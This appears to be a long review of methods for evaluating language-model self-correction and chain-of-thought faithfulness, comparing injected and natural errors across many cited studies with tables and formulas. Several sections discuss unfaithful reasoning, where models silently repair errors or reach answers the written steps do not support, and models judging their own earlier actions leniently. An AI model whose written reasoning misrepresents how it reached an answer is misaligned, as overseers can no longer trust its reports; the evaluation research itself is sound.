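Most evaluators write artificial errors because natural ones take a lot of work to collect. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* used artificial errors so that the location of each one would be known exactly. Artificial errors are sound for some purposes but badly misleading for others. The main evidence against them comes from an attempt to train models on them. A test that shows a model the same error as its own and as someone else's provides the main argument for using them.

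### Training models to correct artificial errors

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues tried to teach small models to correct themselves without reinforcement learning. They used a Qwen2.5, a gemma-3 and a Llama-3.2 model, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudokus.

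They trained two versions of each model for each task. The plain version saw only correct traces. For the other version, a program put one to four errors into 20% of the traces and followed each with a correction. In 1234 × 5678, for example, the program made three changes:

1. It replaced the sum 9872 + 86380 = 96252 with 106252, a carrying mistake.
2. It added the line "Ah! I made a mistake."
3. It gave the correct sum.

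The model was trained to predict the second and third lines but not the faulty one, so that it would learn to correct mistakes without learning to make them.

To test the result, the researchers cut traces right after the first error and had the model continue. They counted the error as recognized if the model's next line admitted a mistake, and as corrected if the line after that was right. Some of the errors came from the program, and the "natural" ones came from the plain version of the same model.

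| Model and task | Recognized, artificial errors | Recognized, natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Qwen2.5 on multiplication was the only case where recognition did not fall drastically from artificial to natural errors. It is a specialized mathematics model whose plain version solved 92% of the problems, which may have helped it check its work. But it corrected only 40% of the natural errors, compared with 99% of the artificial ones. When it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the wrong result a quarter of the time.

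The training also improved final accuracy only a little, by less than 5 percentage points on multiplication and by about 10 points on Sudoku for two of the three models.

### Why matching the errors was not enough

The artificial errors closely resembled the natural ones. Wu and colleagues took 100 faulty multiplication traces from each plain model, cut them just before the error, and had the program generate 10,000 errors at that point. The model's exact error appeared among them in 95% to 99% of cases, depending on the model.

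This match is loose because the program had to produce the error only once. Even if the model makes an error every time, the program has a 95% chance of matching it by producing it at a rate of just 3 in 10,000. The match was often much closer, though. In 70% of Qwen2.5's traces, the program gave the model's exact error a probability above 15%. The researchers did not measure the match for Sudoku, where Qwen2.5's recognition fell to 8%.

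A model can't treat identical texts differently, so the fall in recognition must come from differences in which errors occur on which problems and at which steps. The program inserted errors at random steps, while natural errors occur only at steps the model gets wrong.

In the running sum, a program might change the answer to 88 − 31 from 57 to 67. A model that finds this subtraction easy can detect the error. But suppose the same model often skips the borrow when subtracting, and writes 103 − 46 = 67 instead of 57. If it checks the step, it will probably skip the borrow again, get 67 and miss the error. Both answers are 67, which is 10 too high, but only the first error is easy for this model to catch.

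The recognition rate therefore depends on the mix of easy and hard steps as well as on the errors themselves. Suppose a model recognizes 95% of errors at easy steps and 10% at hard ones. If 90% of the artificial errors are at easy steps and 90% of the natural ones are at hard steps, it recognizes 86.5% of the artificial errors and 18.5% of the natural ones. These numbers are invented, but they produce a drop much like gemma-3's even though the model treats natural and artificial errors alike.

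Hard problems alone can't explain the results. The plain Llama-3.2 got only 2% of the multiplications right, so almost every problem produced a natural error, yet recognition fell sharply for Llama too. Hard steps within those problems could still be a cause. Wu and colleagues also considered whether checking a step was as hard as doing it, so they added Sudoku, where a move is easy to check, but the problem persisted.

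With an open-weight model, an evaluator could partly correct for the difference by giving more weight to artificial errors the model itself would be likely to make at that point. This works only if the program produces enough such errors. Otherwise a few heavily weighted histories determine the result.

### What the training result means for evaluation

Wu and colleagues studied training rather than evaluation. Their plain models could not correct errors, so the other versions learned correction entirely from artificial examples. A large thinking model has usually been trained on its own mistakes during reinforcement learning, so the gap between how well it corrects artificial and natural errors could be much smaller. The scoring was also strict, since a model that identified its error a few lines later got no credit.

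The result shows that a high recovery rate on artificial errors is poor evidence that a model will recover from natural ones, even when the artificial errors look realistic. The result is much weaker evidence about self-conditioning, because a model can imitate errors it fails to notice.

This also weakens other arguments that artificial errors are realistic. *Aegis* (2025) compares artificial failures of AI agents with two collections of real ones. On a numerical measure of difference in meaning, the artificial set was 0.521 away from a real set, and the two real sets were 0.490 apart. Similar averages are a much weaker match than the same error word for word, and even that was not enough in Wu and colleagues' work. Artificial errors can also differ from real ones in position. In the real failures used by *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026), the decisive error tended to come early,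 so the researchers also made artificial sets with the errors concentrated in different thirds of the run.

Artificial errors can still be useful for training. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) put errors into logical proofs, recomputed the later steps, and trained a separate model to find the first bad step. This made the model better at choosing the best of eight answers to logic problems, and there were preliminary signs that it also helped in mathematics. It may be easier for a model to learn from artificial errors how to judge a finished step than how to interrupt its own reasoning.

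Having a language model write the errors may not make them more natural. When Wu and colleagues tried this, the model often stated in its output that it was making a mistake, or wrote an implausible one. *Reflective Recovery* avoids this problem by training on the model's own failed reasoning, again without training it to reproduce the faulty part.

### The same error from two speakers

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it can't fix it, or because it could but doesn't. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one condition the error is in the model's own turn, and the model continues from there. In the other it is in the user's message, and the model replies. If the model corrects only the user's error, it had the ability and did not use it. Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot and defines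 it as

1 − P(right answer | error in the model's turn) / P(right answer | error in the user's message).

Suppose a model reaches the right total 80% of the time when the error 88 − 31 = 67 is in the user's turn, and 20% of the time when it is in the model's own turn. The model's blind spot is 1 − 0.2 / 0.8 = 75%. Accuracies of 4% and 1% would also give 75%, so readers need both accuracies to interpret the ratio.

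Tsui tested 14 open-weight models without thinking, on three sets of questions. The simplest set has answers such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the word problems, GPT-4.1 wrote the errors. The harder mathematics problems use mistakes that another model had really made, so they were natural for that model but not for the ones tested. These are the average shares of right answers:

| Questions | User's error | Model's own turn | Own turn plus "Wait" |
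|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions (286) | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| Word problems (1,313) | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder mathematics (448) | 62% | 20% | 50% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, to about 7%. This is good evidence that the models could often fix the errors. But every history in the benchmark contains an error, so the test can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon correct reasoning.

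Thinking models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors in their own turn. Qwen3-32B got 5% of the own-turn cases right with thinking off, 79% after "Wait", and 89% with thinking on. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. In five ordinary collections of training examples, the median example contained no words that often signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two collections of reasoning by thinking models, the medians were 30 and 170.

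Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 such reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76%. Most of the reduction came from better correction in its own turn, but the model also became worse at fixing the user's errors on two of the three sets, which also lowers the measured blind spot. Tsui measured the reduction only on injected errors, so it doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues.

### Speaker or position?

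The two conditions differ in whether the model has to keep writing, as well as in who seems to have made the error. When the error is in its own turn, the model has often just stated an answer, and it would usually stop there. In Tsui's example, the model's turn already contains "The answer is 3", and the model ends it there. When the user writes the same sentence, the model has to reply, and an obvious reply is to comment on the answer. Part of the blind spot may therefore be a failure to keep writing. Adding "Wait" gets the model to continue as well as suggesting doubt.

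Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the position in the conversation. An evaluator could separate them by putting the error in a completed model turn and having the user ask for the answer again. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) used a similar setup in which models rated code and agents' actions. Models rated an action more leniently when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when it appeared in a user's message. This effect was strongest when the model had produced the action itself, and weak or absent when someone had inserted it. Injected errors may therefore understate how lenient models are towards their own mistakes.

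Tsui also looked for the cause inside two models by measuring how their internal activity differed between errors in the user's turn and errors in the model's own turn. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's activity towards the user-error condition raised its own-turn accuracy on word problems from 2% to 31%, while a random shift of the same size raised it only to 3%. Accuracy on user errors was 65%, so the shift closed less than half of the gap. "Wait" hardly moved the activity in this direction and seems to work through a different mechanism.

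*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) proposes that models amplify errors they generate but not errors they read. That difference can't explain the blind spot, because Tsui inserted the error as text in both conditions.

### The check on natural errors

The comparison between speakers separates missing ability from unused ability, whether the errors are natural or injected. Injected errors mainly provide more usable cases, because models can fix more of them. Tsui argues instead that injected errors are essential, because a model's own errors mix missing ability with unused ability.

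Tsui's own check illustrates this. It presented three models with errors they had really made and left uncorrected, but as if the user had made them. Depending on the model and the set of questions, they fixed between 4.3% and 10.8%. All three models also took the main test. The two in this table did far better on its word problems:

| Model | Injected errors in word problems, shown as the user's | Natural errors in mathematics, shown as the user's |
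|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65% | 10% |

Some of the natural errors are on Olympiad-level problems, but even without the two hardest groups, both models fixed only about 12%. For most of these errors, the check gives no sign that the model had an unused ability to fix them.

The check can't produce a blind-spot figure either. The model's own-turn score is 0% because the sample contains only errors it had failed to correct, so the formula would give 100% if the model fixed even one of them outside its own turn. Tsui recognizes this and treats the result only as a lower bound on the share of errors that the model had the knowledge to catch.

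A small positive result doesn't show that changing the speaker helped. Suppose a model corrects half of all errors at random, whoever made them. An evaluator collects the errors the model left uncorrected and presents them again as the user's. The model then corrects half of them, although its true blind spot is zero.

A second attempt can achieve this much without a change of speaker. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a detector flagged wrong steps in a model's reasoning, and the model corrected up to 11.8% of them when prompted to redo them. The tasks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but trying again might by itself account for a few per cent.

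Keeping only uncorrected errors can also exclude many of the errors an evaluator wants to study. In the pairs of errors that *When to Intervene?* (2026) analysed, AI agents recovered from 56.8% of the later errors without help. A sample without those recoveries would make the agents look much worse at correcting themselves than they are.

Tsui's check therefore shows that models can fix some of the errors they leave uncorrected. It does not support using 64.5% as an estimate for natural errors, and Tsui says the figure describes the controlled test, not how often models fail in use.

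### Natural errors on problems the model can solve

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) avoids part of this problem. Four open-weight models tried each mathematics problem eight times, and Theron kept problems that a model solved in 15% to 85% of its valid attempts, so the model was known to be capable of solving them. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first wrong step in each flawed trace. Theron then cut the trace after that step and sampled eight new continuations, so the score was not automatically zero.

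Three of the models also appear in Tsui's study. The table compares their recovery from another model's real mistakes, in Tsui's harder mathematics set, with recovery from their own:

| Model | Another model's error (Tsui) | With "Wait" | Own error (Theron) | With "Wait, I think Step k contains an error" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 44% | 21% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 19% | 13% | 35% |
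| Phi-4 | 9% | 33% | 3% | 43% |

The percentages don't measure how the two kinds of error differ, because the studies use different problems and Theron's sentence tells the model where the error is. But in both studies, recovery is low without a prompt and much higher with one, so that part of Tsui's result isn't peculiar to injected errors. The figure for Phi-4's own errors is rough because it comes from only 25 traces.

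The models also had to state their confidence after each step. Their stated confidence averaged 95% to 99.9% at their first error, almost the same as at correct steps. This fits the explanation that natural errors look right to the model, but confidence this uniform might not have dropped for an artificial error either.

Theron also lowered the stated confidence in a correct step from 95% to 10%. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 76% to 53% when the prompt included an instruction to recheck steps after low confidence. So a prompt that helps a model recover from errors can lower its accuracy when there is no error. A benchmark made only of flawed histories would not detect this.

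Theron did not also show the models the same errors attributed to someone else, so the study can't measure a blind spot. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) uses a similar selection to measure recovery, with 131 questions that all its models sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. It doesn't attribute the errors to another speaker either.

### Choosing between them

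Artificial errors are the better choice when the evaluator needs to control the location, type or number of errors. They can show whether changing one step changes the answer, or whether more errors in a history cause the model to make more new ones. They can also show that a model has an ability it doesn't use, if the same error appears in both roles.

Evaluators need natural errors, including the ones the model corrects by itself, to estimate how often a model recovers from mistakes in normal use. They also need them to test whether a method for detecting or correcting errors will work in practice. Restricting the test to solvable problems helps show why recovery fails, but not how often.

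*ParaRecover* (2026), a test of agents that use several tools at once, combines natural and injected errors. The natural errors add realism, and the injected ones add variety and difficulty. Such a test should report results for the two sets separately, because a combined score depends on how many of each the test contains.

The missing experiment would independently vary whether an error is natural or artificial and whether the model or the user states it. In the running sum, an evaluator could collect wrong subtractions that a model makes and write similar ones at steps it normally gets right. Each error would appear once in a completed model turn and once in a user's message, followed by the same request for the next total. If changing the speaker had the same effect for both kinds of error, artificial errors could stand in for natural ones in measuring that effect, even if the model recovered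 from the artificial ones far more often.

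## What a changed or unchanged answer shows

Several different processes can lead a model to change its answer after an error is injected, and several can lead it to keep the right one, so neither result alone shows whether the written reasoning drives the answer. This makes the simplest interpretation, given in a grant proposal on Manifund, a site where donors fund research projects, unreliable. It holds that the written reasoning drives the answer if corrupting a step changes it, and that something else does if the model still answers correctly.

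| Answer | What may have happened | What helps to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | The model never used the reasoning | It does equally well without the trace |
| Unchanged | It repaired the error openly | Its new text points out the error |
| Unchanged | It repaired the error silently | Its new text carries the error forward, but its answer is right |
| Unchanged | It solved the question afresh | It fails if the evaluator hides the question |
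| Changed | It built on the faulty step | Its answer is the one the error leads to |
| Changed | It copied a stated result | The effect disappears without that result |
| Changed | Odd text disrupted it | A harmless edit does similar damage |

In the running sum, a reply of −31 after an injected total of 67 is also a changed answer, but −31 doesn't follow from 67, so it is not evidence that the model used the injected total.

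### Silent repair or a fresh solution?

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 and inserted them into the thinking of four open-weight models. On primary-school word problems, three R1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters ended their thinking with a wrong result but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They corrected the error within their thinking in less than 6%. Qwen3-4B did so in 43% of cases, and in another 20% it gave the right final answer after ending its thinking with a wrong result.

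Barez and colleagues count silent correction as evidence of unfaithful reasoning, because a reader who followed the written steps would not reach the answer. When the error was injected, this argument applies only to the text the model itself wrote after the error.

The models might have remembered the answers or solved the problems again. Phan and colleagues found the same pattern on new, non-public problems, which makes memory an unlikely explanation. The pattern also persisted when they hid the question, and when they made the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". They conclude that the models did not bypass the trace. But a trace containing 3 + 4 = 6 still has the right numbers to add, so a model can redo the sum without seeing the question, even if its answer has to begin with a set phrase. The tests make it less likely that the models went back to the question, but they don't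 show whether the models detected the error or redid the arithmetic.

The researchers also report that silent repair almost disappears when the errors are natural. The highest rate, for the 8B model, is 1.9% of all questions. But that model's thinking went wrong on only 17.5% of the questions, so it silently repaired about 11% of its flawed thinking. This is still far below the rate for injected errors, though natural errors also come from harder questions.

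### RFEval and the meaning of "faithful"

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) checked whether each part of a model's output agrees with the next. They had OpenAI's o3 write flawed reasoning for 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code and law. Twelve open-weight models answered each problem twice, once normally and once with the flawed reasoning at the start of their thinking. Then o3 identified which answer the reasoning, the explanation and the final answer each supported.

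A model counts as faithful on a problem if it meets three conditions:

- Its normal output is consistent.
- Its output after the insertion is consistent, meaning that each part supports the same answer as the part before or explicitly says what was wrong with it.
- The insertion changed either the conclusion of its reasoning or its answer.

Han and colleagues used only problems on which the inserted reasoning supported a different answer from the model's normal reasoning. Suppose the model normally concludes and answers −39, and the inserted reasoning leads to −29:

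| What the model does | Consistent | Changed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concludes and answers −29 | Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| Concludes −29 but answers −39 | No | Yes | Unfaithful |
| Points out the error, then concludes and answers −39 | Yes | No | Unfaithful |

The last row is a problem because the best possible recovery gets the same score as a contradiction. Han and colleagues list a self-correction among their examples of faithful responses, but under their formula it can count as faithful only if the model's normal output supported a different answer.

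They report that 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful. The average faithfulness score was 24% for code, 28% for mathematics and 70% for legal decisions. In mathematics, 54% of the failures were due to the model's conclusion not changing. A model that fails only this condition has, by definition, explicitly rejected the flaw and returned to its original conclusion, so part of the low mathematics score probably reflects successful recovery.

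This also complicates Han and colleagues' finding about training. Adding reinforcement learning to a version of MiMo-7B that had learned from worked examples lowered its score from 60% to 46%. They suggest that rewarding correct answers can make reasoning less coherent. But in 69% of the later model's failures, the answer didn't change when it should have, so the model may have become better at rejecting bad reasoning.

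A changed answer could also result from the insertion of outside text rather than from the error in it, because the normal run contains neither. On logic problems, Qwen3-32B's average output fell from 1,608 tokens to 47 after the insertion. Inserting a correct solution by o3 might have shortened it just as much, but the experiment has no such condition. In a small check, graduate students judged the flawed reasoning valid only 65% of the time for code and 75% for mathematics, compared with 90% overall. These two areas also had the lowest scores.

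For two commercial models, the researchers had to put the flawed reasoning in an earlier visible turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87% on mathematics and GPT-5.1 scored 13%. GPT-5.1 often treated the inserted reasoning as if the user had written it, so its score partly measures whether the model accepted the text as its own.

### Does difficulty make reasoning matter?

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* sorts continuations into three groups. In a bypass, the model reaches the right answer without mentioning the error. In a self-correction, it notices the error and gets the answer right. In error propagation, it gets the answer wrong. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

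| Questions | Accuracy without an edit | Bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BBH) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The paper concludes that written reasoning mostly doesn't determine the answer on easy tasks but increasingly does on hard ones. The increase in wrong answers on harder tasks is well supported, since it also appears in Llama-3.1-8B and between MMLU subjects. But a low rate of wrong answers on easy tasks doesn't show that the model ignored its reasoning, because it could also have corrected the wrong step without writing the correction, or solved the problem again.

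Whether a reply counts as a bypass or a self-correction depends heavily on the instructions given to the language model that sorted the replies. Across four versions of the instructions, the share of right answers classed as bypasses ranged from 4% to 89%. Two human annotators agreed on 97% of 500 cases, and they classed many of the paper's self-corrections as bypasses. The paper therefore relies mainly on whether the answer was right.

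Even that measure had errors, because the program that read the answers sometimes picked up a stray letter instead of the model's choice. In a random sample of 25 continuations from the hard reasoning set, the paper's labels gave a propagation rate of 44%, but the annotators found 24%. The hard set still had the highest rate, but by a smaller margin.

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model reasoned from the error, either. When the edit stated a wrong final number, Llama-3.1-8B wrote nothing further in 97.7% of cases, apparently because it treated the statement as a finished answer. The paper's headline results exclude these cases.

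Two checks suggest that odd text was not the main cause on arithmetic. Changing a number by 1 led to wrong answers about as often as roughly doubling it, although a larger change should look stranger. Continuations with wrong answers also reused more of the text unique to the edit. On the hard reasoning set, though, they reused under 2% of it, so this second check provides little evidence there.

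The study has no harmless edit for comparison, which matters most on hard tasks. The models always chose the most probable next token, so rerunning the same text should give the same answer even if a slight change in wording would change it. If correct answers are more fragile on hard questions, any edit will change more of them. Rewording the same step without adding an error would show how much of the increase in changed answers comes from this fragility.

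### Early and late errors

Two studies found opposite patterns in how an error's position affects the answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, 33.5% of early edits, 27.4% of middle ones and 22.5% of late ones led to wrong answers. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that an error usually had its largest effect in the later part of the chain.

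They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and measured how strongly the model favoured the right answer. Let m be the model's score for the first token of the right answer minus its score for the best wrong token, on a common scale. The effect of the error is then

100 × (m after correct reasoning − m after the error) / |m after correct reasoning|.

A result of 100 means the error removed the model's entire preference for the right answer, and a negative result means the error strengthened it. Ye and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on three tasks, with 100 problems each: matching brackets, logic puzzles about invented creatures, and arithmetic word problems. On arithmetic, the average effect was about 96 for DeepSeek-Coder, 97 for Llama-3.1 and 61 for Gemma-2. On the logic puzzles, it was 84, 21 and −52, respectively.

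Ye and colleagues report a "reasoning horizon" 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, after which further steps have little effect or a negative one. Their table supports this poorly. The largest effect falls within that range in only three of the nine combinations of model and task, and in two it falls at the last step.

The difference between the two studies may come from what happens after the error. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, the model continues reasoning, so an early mistake has more steps to spread through. Ye and colleagues ask for the answer straight away, so a late step is close to the answer and may already contain the result. Copying that result would produce a late peak.

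If corrupting a step has little effect, the model may rely on it only weakly, or the earlier steps may already contain enough information. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) describes how to distinguish these cases by changing the step twice, once with the surrounding reasoning intact and once with it disturbed. For example, if a trace states a total of 57 in two places, corrupting one may have no effect unless the other is corrupted too, because the model can use either one.

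Some of the figures also have measurement problems. The arithmetic score uses only the first token of the answer. If the model splits numbers into digits, an error that turns 30 into 32 leaves that token unchanged. The researchers say they kept only problems the model had solved, yet they report a result for Gemma on the bracket task, where its accuracy was 0%.

Gemma's negative result on logic is also hard to interpret. Ye and colleagues suggest that the reasoning interferes with an answer the model has already computed, but the wording of the edits might also have affected the result. A typical edit changes "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus", and the word "No" might make the model more likely to answer "False" whether or not it follows the logic. Ye and colleagues limited how improbable the edited text could be and generated paraphrases as controls, but they report no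 results for the paraphrases, which would have helped to test the effect of wording.

Finding information in a model's internal states doesn't show that the model uses it. In the bracket task, a simple classifier could read the number of open brackets from Gemma's internal states with 82% accuracy, although Gemma never gave the right answer. Similarly, the classifiers in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* could often predict whether a model would follow an error, but adding the corresponding signal to the model's internal states rarely changed what it did.

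### Three contrasts

Telling these explanations apart requires at least four conditions: the question alone, the unedited trace, the trace with a sham edit, and the trace with an injected error. A denotes accuracy in each condition.

- **Effect of editing:** A(sham edit) − A(untouched trace)
- **Effect of the error:** A(error) − A(sham edit)
- **Use of the trace:** A(untouched trace) − A(question alone)

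The usual comparison is A(error) − A(untouched trace), which is the sum of the first two contrasts. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), for example, measures recovery by comparing accuracy with an injected thought and accuracy with no intervention. This can give the wrong ranking, as in this table of invented results:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
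| Question alone | 35% | 89% |
| Untouched trace | 90% | 94% |
| Sham edit | 88% | 72% |
| Error | 70% | 69% |
| Usual comparison | −20 points | −25 points |
| Effect of editing | −2 points | −22 points |
| Effect of the error | −18 points | −3 points |
| Use of the trace | +55 points | +5 points |

Model X loses 18 points because of the error itself, while almost all of Model Y's loss comes from the editing. The usual comparison nevertheless makes the error look more harmful to Model Y. Model Y even does better with no trace than with a harmlessly edited one.

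"Use of the trace" measures how much the trace helps. Model Y gains only 5 points from the trace, but its answers may still depend on it, even on problems the model could have solved alone.

The measured effect of the error also applies only to edited text. *ChainCheck* (2026), which tests whether scoring systems actually read chains of evidence, reports the same limit for its own contrasts, because nobody can construct a broken chain without editing something. If editing makes a model less likely to rely on the text, the error may affect it differently than in an untouched trace.

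Filler text is a reasonable control for deleted reasoning but a poor one for a changed number. *Why2Speak* (2026) replaces the second half of a model's reasoning with neutral text of the same length, to separate the effect of the reasoning's content from the effect of having a reasoning section. But *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that filler generally disturbed models more than a paraphrase did.

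Even the question-only condition has more than one version. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes one version that replaces the model's reasoning with an ellipsis but keeps the reasoning in the prompt's worked examples, and another that also removes the reasoning from the examples. The first should be easier, according to the paper, because the model can still learn from the examples. An injection experiment should keep the prompt the same and remove only the model's own trace.

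Accuracy alone can't show whether a model followed an error or got confused. The evaluator should also count how often the model gives the specific wrong answer that the error leads to, such as −29, and subtract how often it gives that answer after a sham edit. Garcia makes a similar correction by subtracting how often a model gives the same wrong answer when given only the question.

Results from adding mistakes to reasoning and from paraphrasing it can't replace each other. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to do better on one of four tests that corrupt reasoning, a set that includes these two. Scores on the other tests improved in only 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions.

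### The cost of keeping only correct answers

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* and Ye and colleagues both started from problems the model had answered correctly. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured how much this choice matters. In their arithmetic tasks, a program can calculate the exact answer that follows from an edited step, so they could score every trace, including those whose original answer was wrong.

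Let F be 1 if the model gives the answer that follows from the edit and 0 if it doesn't, and let C be 1 if its original answer was correct and 0 if not. Keeping only the correct cases changes the measured rate by

Cov(F, C) / P(C = 1),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if models follow edits more often on problems they had solved. Suppose a model solves half the problems and follows the edit on 90% of those but only 70% of the rest. The true rate is 80%, but an evaluator who keeps only the solved problems reports 90%.

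For GLM-5.3, the difference was 7.4 percentage points over 1,000 tasks. Differences in the number of editable operations, a rough measure of difficulty, accounted for 43% of it. The gap will vary between tasks, but 7.4 points is larger than many effects that evaluators want to measure. The running sum allows the same solution.

### When the source changes the effect

An error may do more or less harm depending on who wrote the text around it. To test this, the evaluator needs a sham edit and an error from each source. The interaction is the difference between the two error effects:

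[A(error, own text) − A(sham, own text)] − [A(error, outside text) − A(sham, outside text)]

Suppose an inserted error lowers accuracy from 90% to 75% in the model's own text and from 80% to 75% in another model's text. The drops are 15 and 5 points, so the interaction is −10 points. An experiment that used only outside text would underestimate the harm by 10 points. If the interaction were zero, outside text would give the right estimate of the error's effect, even if using outside text lowered accuracy overall. The same formula works for comparing an error in the model's turn with one in the user's.

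*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports another kind of large interaction, between the type of edit and the type of problem. On primary-school problems, changing a number led to wrong answers 2.6 percentage points less often than changing words. On multi-step arithmetic, it did so 45.9 points more often, so the effect differed by 48.5 points between the two types of problem.

An interaction measured in percentage points can also come from different starting accuracies. An error that reduces the odds of success by the same factor in both cases might lower accuracy from 98% to 90% in one and from 60% to 22% in the other. Evaluators should therefore report all four accuracies as well as the interaction.

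### How many problems are enough?

An evaluator needs about 1,100 problems in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75% at the usual 5% significance level, if the conditions use different problems. Detecting a five-point fall when accuracy is around 50% takes about 1,560 problems in each condition.

Using the same problems in both conditions is more efficient. If D is the share of problems whose result differs between the conditions and d is the difference in accuracy, the evaluator needs roughly

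7.85 × D / d²

problems. Suppose the error turns 10% of the answers from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. D is then 0.15 and d is 0.05, so about 470 problems are enough. With only 100 problems and the same D, the evaluator could reliably detect a difference of about 11 points but not one of five.

Running each problem several times reduces random variation within a problem, but 20 problems run 30 times each can't replace 600 different problems. Detecting a five-point interaction is harder still, requiring roughly 2,200 problems in each of the four conditions, or 8,800 in total, if each condition uses different problems and accuracies are about 75% to 80%.
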